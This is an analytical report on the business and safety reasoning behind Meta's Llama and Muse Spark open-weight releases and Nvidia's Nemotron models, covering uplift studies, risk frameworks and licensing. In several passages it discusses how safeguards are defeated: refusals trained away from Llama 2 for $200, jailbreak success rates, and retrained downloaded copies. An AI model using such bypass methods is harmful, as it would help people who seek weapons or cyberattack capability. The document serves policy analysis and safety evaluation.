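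Patel asked Zuckerberg whether he would give away a model that had cost $10 billion to develop. Zuckerberg said he would if it helped Meta. He expected the company to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI over time, perhaps more than $100 billion, so outsiders who made its models 10% cheaper to run could save it billions. On $100 billion of spending, the saving would be $10 billion, which equals the cost of the model in Patel's question. Under the release rule, though, the saving would only have to exceed what Meta lost by sharing the model, not what it spent on training. The 10% was an illustration, and Meta has not published an estimate of how much it saved by releasing Llama.

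This differs somewhat from Spolsky's argument. Zuckerberg expected Meta to gain mainly as a very large user of AI, because its costs would fall and its tools would improve. He did not claim that people would spend more time on Facebook because other companies had Llama. He told investors that openness also helped Meta recruit researchers, and that Meta could add new ideas to its products more easily if the rest of the industry built on the same software.

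In the interview with Patel, he said that release might stop making sense if the model itself became more of the product, because releasing it would then mean "commoditizing yourself". He did not think Meta was in that position yet.

### What Meta tested before releasing Llama 3.1

Meta ran several tests of uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's ability to carry out a harmful act, and published the results on the day of the release. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) reports that the company had not found meaningful uplift for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons.

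*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, describes the test for chemical and biological weapons. Teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal scientific training, while others had some training and practical experience. The control teams could use only the internet. The rest could also use Llama 3, which Meta had connected to web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers.

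Experts then scored each plan on how the team would acquire the agent, produce it, turn it into a weapon and deliver it. The teams with Llama did not score significantly higher, either overall or when Meta looked separately at chemical and biological attacks and at the models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights. Meta concluded that release carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely or more dangerous.

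A result that is not statistically significant can still hide a real effect, especially in a small study. Meta says it checked in advance that it had enough participants, but the paper does not report how many there were or how they scored, so outsiders cannot tell how large an effect the test could have missed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research and found that no study comparing a language model with the internet had shown a significant increase in risk. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) points out that some earlier studies were short and had only 8 to 10 participants.

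*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's hacking test in more detail. Meta recruited 62 of its employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems and half with other technical backgrounds. Each spent an hour on a simulated attack with internet access, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with access to both the internet and the 405-billion-weight model.

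| Group | Change in attack phases completed | Time saved per phase |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% more | 9 min 12 s |
| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s |

Neither group's change in the number of completed phases was statistically significant, and no novice completed a whole attack. The results varied so much between people that the test could detect only large effects. Everyone worked without the model first, so some may have done better when they used it because of practice. Others ran short of time in the second hour, which would have made the model look less useful.

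Wan and colleagues also let the models attack a computer without human help. The models found open entry points but never broke in. The largest Llama exploited deliberate security flaws in small programs better than any other model tested, beating OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo by more than 20%. In simulated phishing, where an attacker tricks someone into compromising their own security, human graders rated the largest Llama slightly less persuasive than GPT-4 Turbo. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama was unlikely to be more dangerous in phishing than models the public could already use.

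That argument is about marginal risk, but its comparison with GPT-4 Turbo makes release look safer than it was, because OpenAI could still cut off a user who misused its model. Wan and colleagues recommended that cloud companies use Llama Guard 3, a filter Meta released with the model, but an attacker running Llama privately could leave it out.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected that Meta seemed to have tested only the version it had trained to refuse dangerous requests. The group's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) noted that researchers had removed the safeguards from Llama 2 for $200, and called Meta's work a closed-source safety test of an open-source system. The objection does not apply to the phishing test, for which Wan and colleagues used a version without safety training. But Meta mentions no such version in its account of the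 weapons test. The test therefore does not show how much help a modified Llama could have given, which matters because anyone can modify the model.

### Whether Meta had already decided

Zuckerberg announced the policy of openness before Meta could have tested the finished Llama 3 models. On February 1, 2024, he told investors that Meta's strategy was to release general infrastructure, including Llama 3, "which is training now". Meta was still training the largest version in April, when it released the smaller ones.

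Zuckerberg told Patel that he had not committed to releasing everything, and that Meta would hold back a model if its abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. When Patel asked what would count as such a change, Zuckerberg said that was hard to answer in the abstract. Patel suggested that Meta write down in advance which results would stop a release, as other developers had done. Zuckerberg called this a fair point, but said Meta was focusing on present harms such as fraud and violence. Meta later published a framework with risk thresholds.

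Meta might still have stopped the release if the tests had shown a serious danger. But it had published no threshold for that decision, and it had business reasons to go ahead. Because the results gave Meta no reason to stop, the case doesn't show whether it would have chosen safety or profit if the two had conflicted.

### The safety argument in the 2024 letter

Zuckerberg argued in the letter that open models would be safer than closed ones. On accidental harm, he reasoned that more people can examine an open model and find its faults. On deliberate harm, he distinguished individuals and small groups from powerful states.

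He wrote that small groups could already find a lot of dangerous information online, so a model should be judged by whether it added to what they could quickly find with a search engine. If future models helped them do more than that, he thought the best protection would be for everyone to have similar models, because governments and large companies could use their greater computing power to stop weaker attackers. He thought states such as China would probably steal closed models anyway, so keeping models closed would mainly disadvantage smaller companies and universities.

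The argument is most convincing for computer security, where a defender with a strong model can find and fix flaws before an attacker uses them. The main objection is that other kinds of attack may not work this way. A defender with more computing power cannot instantly vaccinate a population, and a single successful biological attack could cause enormous harm. When Patel asked in April 2024 what would happen if bioweapons were different, Zuckerberg replied that he did not know that everything worked like computer security, and that bioweapons were a reasonable worry. He suggested leaving some dangerous knowledge out of a model's training, but conceded that a sufficiently malicious user could be a risk if no other AI could counter them.

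He worried more about a hostile government or untrustworthy company having a much stronger model than everyone else. That is a serious reason to want widely available AI, but it does not show that any particular model is safe to release. A model could reduce the concentration of power and still make a biological attack easier. Whoever decides whether to release it would have to weigh both effects, and Meta's uplift tests addressed only the second.

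### Llama 4 and the 2025 letter

Zuckerberg told investors in January 2025 that Meta had meant Llama 3 to make open models competitive, and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead". In April Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, with about 2 trillion weights. It gave no release date for Behemoth, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. The license excluded developers in the European Union, which Meta attributed to uncertainty about the EU's AI law, The Decoder reported.

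The reception was weak. Maverick stood 35th on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, when Patel interviewed Zuckerberg again for *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months* (2025). Zuckerberg said his team had easily tuned a version of Maverick to rank near the top, but had not tuned the released version this way. He also said Meta had designed the models for its own assistant, where people prefer a good answer in half a second to an excellent one in half a minute.

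This explanation partly fits the complement account, since a company that earns money from its apps should build models that suit those apps. But it fits poorly with the goal of leading the field. The weak reception also raises doubts about the later gains. Llama had attracted many outside developers since 2023, but their work did not keep it ahead of DeepSeek and other newcomers. One possible reason is that openly published improvements help competitors as well as Meta.

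The complement account also has trouble explaining why Meta kept training its own models once others were giving away good ones. When Patel asked about this, Zuckerberg said no other model was exactly what Meta wanted. At its scale, small differences in speed and cost mattered. He also feared that other companies would stop releasing models if Meta did, and mentioned Google's Android, which he said had become steadily less open. These are reasons to control the supply of models, beyond wanting them to be cheap.

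In Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence*, published on July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg wrote about giving everyone an AI that surpasses human abilities and helps them pursue their own goals. He said such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, read this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to release less. But Zuckerberg was again promoting open models in August 2026, when Meta released Muse Glimmer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026).

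In 2024 Zuckerberg said Meta might one day keep a model closed if it was too dangerous or had become the product itself. In the 2025 letter he mentioned only danger, but he cited no test result and set no threshold. He also described a personal AI that people would use throughout the day on Meta's apps and glasses, which is much closer to a product than to infrastructure. Both of his earlier reasons could have led to the caution in the letter.

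## Meta's Muse Spark in 2026: judged unsuitable for release, then released

Meta applied that caution to its next major model. On April 8, 2026, it launched Muse Spark, the first product of its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights closed. Fortune (2026) noted that few people could use the model outside Meta's own products, "at least for the moment". In a May 13 interview with Core Memory, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, called Muse Spark unsuitable for open-sourcing. On October 15, Meta published the weights of a later version.

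After releasing Llama 3.1, Meta adopted written rules for judging whether a model was too dangerous to release. In July it also began offering outside developers access to Muse Spark through an API. Outsiders can therefore assess the October release against Meta's own rules and in light of a business that looks more like OpenAI's than it did in 2024.

### What Meta released, and when

Wang called Muse Spark 1.0 unsuitable for release, but Meta released a different version. Meta launched three more versions before October.

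| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Muse Spark 1.0 | Closed |
| July 9 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed, with access through an API |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at first |
| August 10 | Muse Glimmer | Open |
| September 2 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed |
| October 15 | Muse Spark Open, based on version 1.2 | Open |
| By October 21 | Muse Wonder | Closed |

Meta first released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer. It has 30 billion weights and is distilled from Muse Spark, according to a copy of its model card on Hugging Face's *Optime 30B*, a third party's page for a differently named model. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists its license as Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source license. In the card on Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta rates Glimmer's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower.

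On the day it released Glimmer, Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It did so just over nine weeks later. In the meantime, Meta launched version 1.3 and would not say whether it would release those weights too, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

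Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them at a time. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta engineers, says that Meta gave the August model extra safety training before publishing it. It also says that the open model and the newer, closed version 1.3 share a base model, which is the result of the first and largest stage of training. The two therefore differ in their later training, which shapes how a model behaves.

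Meta kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Wang cited security and performance as the reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). The October release therefore opened a strong model when Meta already had better ones.

The release may also have been less of a reversal than it seems. Before the April launch, MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models* reported that Meta might offer a few versions under an open-source license. If Meta had always planned to open some versions and keep others closed, it carried out that plan late. Wang's remark in May fits this account only if he meant the version Meta had at the time, not the whole family.

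### How Meta decides whether a model is too dangerous

On April 8, the day Muse Spark launched, Meta published the rules that applied to it, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Under the framework, staff first set out what they expect a model to be able to do and how Meta plans to deploy it, which can range from internal use to publishing the weights. They then choose a reference class, a set of comparable models from Meta and other developers, which helps them track the new model's progress and anticipate its risks.

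Next, staff test the model, usually before adding safeguards. The tests concern three kinds of catastrophe: chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI. For each, Meta has written threat scenarios that describe how the catastrophe could come about. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk then give the model one of three ratings:

- moderate or lower, if it could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario;
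- high, if deploying it could substantially contribute to one;
- critical, if merely continuing to develop it could do so, or if it would be the essential factor in a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk.

Meta can still deploy a model with a high risk rating, but only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Staff add the safeguards, test them and assess the risk again. Meta calls the result the residual risk. The chief AI officer or the director then approves the model or asks for more tests or stronger safeguards.

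Meta rated Muse Spark 1.0's chemical and biological risk high before safeguards and moderate or lower after them. Version 1.1 received the same ratings in July, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). The high rating covered both small groups with low or moderate skill obtaining known weapons of medium impact and skilled groups obtaining weapons as dangerous as the worst known ones. Meta also could not rule out a high rating for cyberattack risk in version 1.1, but again judged the risk remaining after safeguards to be moderate or lower.

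The rules give Wang a lot of power. He leads the development of Meta's models and approves their release, and the director of alignment and risk works under him. Meta's framework provides for internal reviews, board oversight and whistleblower protection, but it does not require anyone outside the company to agree to a release.

Zuckerberg addressed this concern in August in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published on the day of the Glimmer release. He argued that spreading powerful AI widely would be safer than concentrating it. He also proposed a safety governance system with an independent board, according to Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026), a Chinese summary of the essay. Such a board would matter most if it could block a release, because Wang would still decide if it could only give advice.

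### What the rating means once people can change the weights

The residual risk of Muse Spark 1.0 and 1.1 was low partly because of measures that work only while Meta runs the model and would not protect downloaded copies. In the report on version 1.1, Meta describes tools to deter persistent misuse and to look for suspicious patterns in a user's activity over time, and says it designed some safeguards specifically for the API.

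The refusals that Meta trains into a model do come with the weights, and Meta strengthened them for Muse Spark Open. A PyTorch post describes the aim as making the model harder to misuse when it runs without outside filters. This should help against someone who downloads the model and tries to trick it with clever wording, but it may do little against someone who trains the refusals away, as researchers did with Llama 2 for $200. The same post recommends TorchTitan, a tool that supported fine-tuning Muse Spark Open for any purpose from the day Meta released the model.

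If a downloader removes the refusals, the resulting model is close to the one Meta tested before adding safeguards. The rating from that test, which was high for versions 1.0 and 1.1, is then more relevant than the later one.

Results for those two versions illustrate the difference. The scores below are out of 100 and come from Meta's report on version 1.1.

| Test | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
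| Solving problems in virology experiments | 49.7 | 52.0 |
| Using biological design software | 39.2 | 55.2 |
| Evading checks on orders for DNA | 54.1 | 63.2 |
| Hacking exercises solved on the first try | 65.4 | 92.9 |
| Refusing dangerous biology requests | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| Attempts to bypass refusals that succeeded | 25.2 | 0.5 |

The last row shows a great improvement for a company that runs the model itself. But someone who has removed the refusals cares only about the first four rows, and by those measures version 1.1 was the more dangerous of the two. Meta concluded that version 1.1 was more capable but did not create qualitatively new chemical or biological risks. Version 1.1 was also far behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the more realistic hacking tests, scoring 0.5 on one of them while GPT-5.5 scored 26.

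Under the April framework, if Meta is considering an open release, staff must assume that attackers can fine-tune the model. They must also try to train it in the dangerous skills themselves, to estimate how capable it could become. Applied strictly, these rules make it difficult to openly release any model whose rating before safeguards is high.

Meta could still justify such a release, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that an attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge. But Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the April post that accompanied Muse Spark, already lists filtering of training data among the company's protections, and version 1.0 still received a high rating.

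Meta could also argue that few attackers can afford to modify so large a model, since its framework allows it to consider the cost of misuse. Meta advertises in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model runs on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, but fine-tuning it normally takes much more hardware. The expense might stop a small group of amateurs, but not the well-resourced experts in Meta's other biological scenario. The amateurs would also face a much smaller obstacle if someone else published a modified copy, because they would only have to run it.

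Meta does not allow anonymous downloads of the official files from Hugging Face, according to Mixpeek, a company that sells AI search tools. But others can share copies. Unsloth, for example, offers *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a version converted for a popular program that runs models on personal computers.

Meta's framework also gives an example of what the company considers an adequate safeguard against biological misuse. On a test called BioTIER, a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of dangerous requests, and at least 40% when testers use a typical set of attacks. Version 1.1 refused 97.7% of the dangerous requests made without those attacks. The example sets no threshold for a model that an attacker has retrained, which is the most important case for an open release.

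### Better safety training as an explanation

In its own account of the October release, Meta emphasizes safety training and says it did extra training because of the particular concerns that open weights raise. There is good evidence that Meta had become better at this training, since attempts to bypass the model's refusals succeeded about a quarter of the time with version 1.0 and one time in 200 with version 1.1.

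This could explain why Meta felt more comfortable in October than in May. A model that resists trickery without outside filters is safer to publish, because many people who misuse models will not bother to retrain them. But that resistance only partly addresses the risk that made the first rating high. To show that the training solved the problem, Meta would need results for a copy of Muse Spark Open that skilled people had tried to retrain for harm.

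Meta's announcement gives no such results. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". It wrote only that the model met its thresholds for release and that the results "demonstrate strong safeguards". In April, Meta had used the same three words about Muse Spark 1.0, which it kept closed, so the phrase cannot explain why only one of the models was fit for release.

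In its April framework, Meta commits to publishing a report in connection with each major release and to updating it when a closed model becomes open. The model card may supply much of the same information. But if the full report comes out after the weights and outside experts find a serious flaw in it, it will be too late to withdraw the weights.

### Changes in Meta's rules

A firm can also make a model releasable by changing the standard it has to meet. Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025 and replaced it with a second framework in April 2026. By October it was using a third, the *Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework*. The first two differ in several ways that affect open releases.

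| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model is high-risk if | it gives significant uplift toward a threat scenario | deploying it could substantially contribute to one |
| Meta's response to high risk | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Meta's response to critical risk | Stop development | Continue only if the risk is acceptable |
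| Open release | Meta intends to continue it | Meta shares weights when its process allows |
| Who approves | A leadership team | Chief AI officer or director of alignment and risk |

The new labels, especially the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", suggest a bigger loosening of the rules for high-risk models than Meta made in practice. In 2025, Meta already told staff to reduce a high risk to a moderate one, and it allowed the release of moderate-risk models. In the April version, Meta says openly that a model first rated high-risk can be deployed.

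Other changes made the rules stricter. In 2025 a model was critical only if it would uniquely enable a threat scenario. Under the April rules, a model can be critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to one, which Meta defines as being a material factor in it. Meta also added loss of control as a category of risk, promised much more detailed reports, and dropped its statement that it intended to keep releasing models openly.

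The April rules cannot explain what changed between May and October, because they were already in force when Meta launched Muse Spark and when Wang called it unsuitable. If a rule change made the difference, it must have come with the third framework. Meta still used the April rules for version 1.1 on July 9, so it switched to the third framework in the three months before the open release. This timing suggests that the new framework may have contributed to the decision.

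The October announcement does not describe the new thresholds or compare them with the old ones, so Meta may have made them stricter, looser or just clearer. Applying the April rules to Muse Spark Open would help explain the release. If the model failed them but passed the newer ones, the reason would be the change of rules. If it passed both, the reason would have to be the model or its safeguards.

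### Stronger open models from rivals

Between May and October, other companies released stronger open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable open-weight model from the United States, apparently without claiming that it beats the best Chinese models. If a malicious user could already download an equally capable model, releasing Muse Spark Open would add little risk.

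Whether Meta's rules allow this argument depends on what staff compare a model with. The 2025 framework covered only outcomes that nobody could bring about "with existing tools and resources". Existing AI models would presumably count as tools, so the framework could stop covering a danger once someone else's model had made it possible. In April, Meta changed the comparison to existing tools without general-purpose AI. A danger now stays covered no matter how many other models make it possible.

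However, the April framework also contains the older kind of comparison. It defines an uplift study as an experiment in which the control group can use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Suppose Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3 were equally helpful to someone planning an attack. A study that gave the control group Kimi K3 would find no uplift from Muse Spark Open, but one that gave it only books and search engines might find a large effect. Both results would be correct, and Meta could use the first to defend a release and the second to justify a high rating.

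Under the framework, Meta also considers test results and reported incidents from other relevant models when it assesses residual risk. This gives Meta another way to account for Kimi K3, though the comparison becomes more permissive each time someone releases a stronger model.

The timing fits this explanation fairly well, since Meta made its promise in August, soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3. But in its announcement, Meta did not cite rival open models as a reason or compare their dangerous abilities with those of Muse Spark Open. In the summary tables of its July report, Meta compared version 1.1 only with closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Like the earlier comparison of Llama 3.1 with GPT-4 Turbo, this is little evidence of the effect of publishing weights.

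Rival models also give Meta a commercial reason to release, consistent with Habibi's finding about firms with a small lead. Kimi K3 would have reduced both the added danger of releasing Muse Spark 1.2 and the money Meta could earn by keeping it closed, so the release date is not evidence of which effect mattered more to Meta.

### What Meta sells now

In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that Meta could afford to give Llama away because it did not sell access to models. That argument weakened in July 2026, when *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* announced a new model that Meta also made available through its own API. In April, *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, had already described Muse Spark as Meta's closed alternative to its earlier open-weight strategy.

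Under the release rule, selling access should make a firm less willing to publish its models. Yet Meta published more after it opened the Muse Spark API than in the months before, so lost sales alone cannot explain the change of course. They do help explain which models Meta chose. It published a small model and then a version it had already replaced with 1.3, while keeping 1.3 and Muse Wonder for its own services.

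The licenses follow a similar pattern. Anyone can use the small Muse Glimmer under a standard open-source license, but Muse Spark Open is covered by Meta's own Muse Model License, which Meta describes as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. This implies other developers must pay or accept restrictions. As with Llama's limit of 700 million users, Meta seems to have kept some control over commercial use of the more valuable model.

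Even so, the release probably costs Meta some business. Seven other companies or marketplaces, including Groq and Together AI, offered access to Muse Spark Open from the first day. A customer satisfied with that model no longer needs Meta's API. Payments from these hosts would offset some of the loss, but the announcement does not say whether Meta receives any.

Meta could make up for this in several ways. When Muse Spark launched in April, it did worse than its rivals at coding and multi-step tasks, according to *Life After Llama*. A free model built for this work could attract developers who would otherwise use products from OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta also has a coding product, Muse Code, which it used with Muse Spark Open to demonstrate the release. If developers who adopt the free model choose Muse Code to work with it, Muse Code is a complement in Spolsky's sense.

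Meta may also hope for the savings that Zuckerberg described in 2024. It published the model with software that makes it run faster on Nvidia and AMD chips, and it invited others to tune that software for more kinds of hardware. Wider chip support would make Meta less dependent on any one supplier. Meta's own engineers increased overall speed on one AMD chip by 3%, so that gain is not yet evidence that outsiders will save the company money.

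Meta's apps and devices are still the complement with the greatest potential. Huxiu suggests that Meta wants to build a personal AI around its social networks, messaging services and smart glasses, which rivals cannot copy by downloading a model. A free Muse Spark would not weaken these products much, and it might encourage developers to build tools that work with them. This is close to the complement explanation for Llama's release, though Meta has published no estimate of how much such tools would earn it.

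Muse Wonder is the best test of whether safety or business decides which models Meta releases, because Meta has both kinds of reason to keep it closed. Wang mentioned security, which suggests a concern about danger, and performance, which could mean quality, cost or the advantage of having the best model. If Meta opens Wonder as soon as it has a stronger replacement, without new evidence that retrained copies are safe, a model's age will seem to matter more to Meta than its risk. If Meta keeps an obsolete Wonder closed because of a published test result, despite having little left to earn from it, that would be the first clear case of Meta putting safety ahead of a release it had commercial reasons to make.

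## Nvidia's Nemotron models: open weights from a chip seller

Nvidia sells the chips and computing systems that many developers use to train and run their models. It also trains its own Nemotron models and publishes the weights. Anyone who runs a Nemotron model has to buy or rent computing power, so Nvidia has a more direct way to gain than Meta, which has to hope that outsiders' improvements will eventually lower its costs. RedMonk concludes that Nvidia simply wants to sell as much hardware as possible, and that its profit margins can cover the cost of models that help it do so.

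Nvidia's revenue was $82 billion in the quarter to April 2026. If a model cost $500 million to develop, a rise of about 0.6% in that quarter's revenue would equal the cost, though Nvidia would also have to pay to make the extra chips.

### Two ways a free model can sell chips

Nvidia's sales of chips for running models depend on three things:

chip sales = number of uses × chip spending per use × Nvidia's share of that spending

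A free model can increase how much AI is used. McGraw Hill's *Why AI’s Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI*, an article for business students, argues that a cheaper model may let more organizations afford AI, so that more models run in offices and data centers. A host that pays nothing to the model's developer can charge less, but each use still takes the same amount of computing. Nvidia therefore gains from any increase in use, even if total spending on AI doesn't rise.

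A free model can also change who buys the chips. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and any company that buys at that scale can bargain for lower prices. A hospital or a small cloud company cannot design a chip, so it has to buy or rent someone else's. If work moves from a few giant developers to many smaller firms that run downloaded models, Nvidia's share of the chip market may rise even if total use stays the same.

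The table separates the two effects, using invented numbers.

| Situation | Uses | Chip spending per use | Nvidia's share | Nvidia's sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 100 | $1.00 | 50% | $50 |
| More use, same buyers | 150 | $1.00 | 50% | $75 |
| Same use, more small buyers | 100 | $1.00 | 80% | $80 |
| Both effects | 150 | $1.00 | 80% | $120 |
| Both, with half the computing per use | 150 | $0.50 | 80% | $60 |

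Investors feared something like the last row when DeepSeek's R1 became prominent in January 2025. In this example Nvidia still earns more than before the release, but it would earn less if the number of uses or its share had not risen.

The effect on the number of uses is more dependable than the effect on Nvidia's share, because people can run an open-weight model on any suitable chip. Many rent computing from Amazon or Google, which may run the models on their own chips, and Meta has tuned Muse Spark Open for chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival.

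Nvidia's public statements are consistent with both effects. In *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, written for the company in October 2026 during an Nvidia conference in Berlin, Briski (2026) said organizations can customize its models with local data and "deploy on infrastructure they control". When organizations control their own infrastructure, there are usually more buyers of chips. Six weeks later, in Washington, Nvidia presented its open models as a way to advance American technology leadership. The goals of European independence and American leadership differ, but governments and companies need chips to pursue either one. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also published the July 2026 letter against restrictions on open models.

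People also need chips to run Kimi K3 or DeepSeek's models, so none of this fully explains why Nvidia trains models itself. One likely reason is that Nvidia can design its own models to run especially well on its hardware. Another is that it cannot count on others to keep releasing good models, or on governments to keep allowing companies to use Chinese ones.

### What Nvidia releases

NVIDIA (2025) announced the Nemotron 3 family in December 2025, with models named Nano, Super and Ultra in order of size. The later models discussed below are from the 3.5 generation.

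| Model | Released in 2026 | Weights | Weights used at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 4 | 550 billion | 55 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | August 11 | 30 billion | 3 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | October | 74 billion | 9 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | October | 120 billion | 12 billion |

At its release, Ultra scored higher than any other American open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*. Nvidia is planning larger models and wants Nemotron 4 to challenge the best open models in the world, according to a report in The Information cited by Reuters in *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026). Nvidia has since announced that the first Nemotron 4 model, Super, will arrive in early 2027, with a more powerful Ultra to follow (Faisal,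 2026, *Nvidia Unveils Nemotron 4*).

Ultra, Lightning and Bolt all use the OpenMDW-1.1 license, which the Linux Foundation submitted to the Open Source Initiative for approval in August 2026. RedMonk counts 19 Nvidia models under it, along with models from IBM and other developers. Meta and Moonshot, by contrast, wrote their own licenses to protect their businesses. Nvidia has little reason to copy Meta's limit of 700 million users, because a company of that size could become a very large chip customer if it adopted Nemotron.

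Nvidia also publishes much more than weights. With Ultra, it released training data, the recipes it used to train the model, and reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that let a model learn from its successes and failures. Meta would help its competitors by publishing all this, but companies that compete with Nvidia's models are also potential customers, since training takes a great many chips.

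Nvidia does favor its own hardware in the design of the models. It trained Ultra on its Blackwell chips in NVFP4, a format that stores most numbers in four bits, according to LabIndex's *Nemotron 3 Ultra*. Blackwell chips can calculate directly in this format. At four bits each, 550 billion weights take up about 275 gigabytes, versus 1,100 in the more common 16-bit format. NVIDIA (2026) publishes Ultra in both formats and recommends the NVFP4 version to people with less hardware. The model card for Lightning includes instructions for DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that Nvidia sells. People can still use the models on other chips, but the design gives them a reason to prefer Nvidia's.

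### How Nvidia assesses risk

The evaluation group METR includes Nvidia in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review of twelve developers' published rules for dangerous models. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets out Nvidia's rules, which apply from August 2025. It states that Nvidia was not developing any frontier models at the time, but it defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the abilities of the most advanced existing models. Under that definition, Nvidia could release the weights of a model as capable as the best closed one without releasing a frontier model.

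Staff first rate a product from MR1 to MR5 on its intended use, its capabilities and how autonomously it acts. The highest of the three ratings determines who has to approve it:

- at MR5, an independent committee, such as Nvidia's own AI ethics committee, approves a detailed risk assessment;
- at MR4, the head of the business unit approves it;
- at MR3, engineers document their tests and safeguards and review them periodically;
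- at MR1 and MR2, engineers document their test results.

Models with "a wide variety of undefined capabilities" are rated MR5, as are agents that act without a user's approval. Nvidia recommends Lightning for long-running autonomous agents, so a literal reading of these criteria could put even this small model at MR4 or MR5. Molecule discovery and healthcare are both rated MR3. Nvidia's specialized biology models, such as CodonFM 5B, which helps design new treatments, would therefore seem not to need a senior manager's approval unless they are also highly autonomous.

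In the detailed assessment, staff give each hazard a score between 1 and 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (difficulty of detection + unpredictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4, and each of the other factors from 0.5 to 2. The formula does not include the number of people harmed. Suppose staff thought a model was very unlikely to help someone start an epidemic, but that the harm would be permanent, gradual, hidden at first and random. The score would be 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (2 + 2) = 10. A chatbot that often insulted customers, causing brief, immediate and obvious harm at random, would score 4 × (0.5 + 2) × (0.5 + 2) = 25. Simkin and colleagues write that relative scores matter more than exact ones, but here the formula wrongly ranks the insulting chatbot above the epidemic risk.

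They do require staff to test frontier models against extreme but plausible scenarios. The hazards they list include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. However, the requirement covers only models that meet the definition of a frontier model.

Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia has fewer ways to reduce risk when people can download a model. In their example of a completed assessment, which concerns disinformation, the score falls from 49 to 5 after Nvidia blocks harmful prompts, limits the number of requests and adds a hidden watermark to the output. Only the watermark might still work on downloaded copies. The example seems to be only a template, since no combination of the permitted values produces 49.

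The rules are also vague about testing for the worst dangers. They name WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. For cyberattacks, they suggest adapting an ordinary programming test, and for toxic chemicals, repurposing a database of molecules. They include red teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, but not uplift studies or attempts to train a model to be harmful before its release. They set no test result at which Nvidia would withhold the weights.

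Amazon, which also sells computing, went further with a closed model. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues) used benchmarks, expert red teaming and uplift studies to check whether the model exceeded set thresholds for release. Nvidia's approach is closer to the norm for open weights. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four testing practices it proposes, and most met none.

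Nvidia has built much more ambitious models since it wrote these rules. By June 2026, it was describing Nemotron 3 Ultra as "frontier-scale" (NVIDIA, 2026). The term refers to size, so it does not strictly contradict Nvidia's earlier statement that it had no frontier models in development. But a method that leaves so much to judgment becomes harder to defend as the models become more capable.

### What misuse tests of Nemotron show

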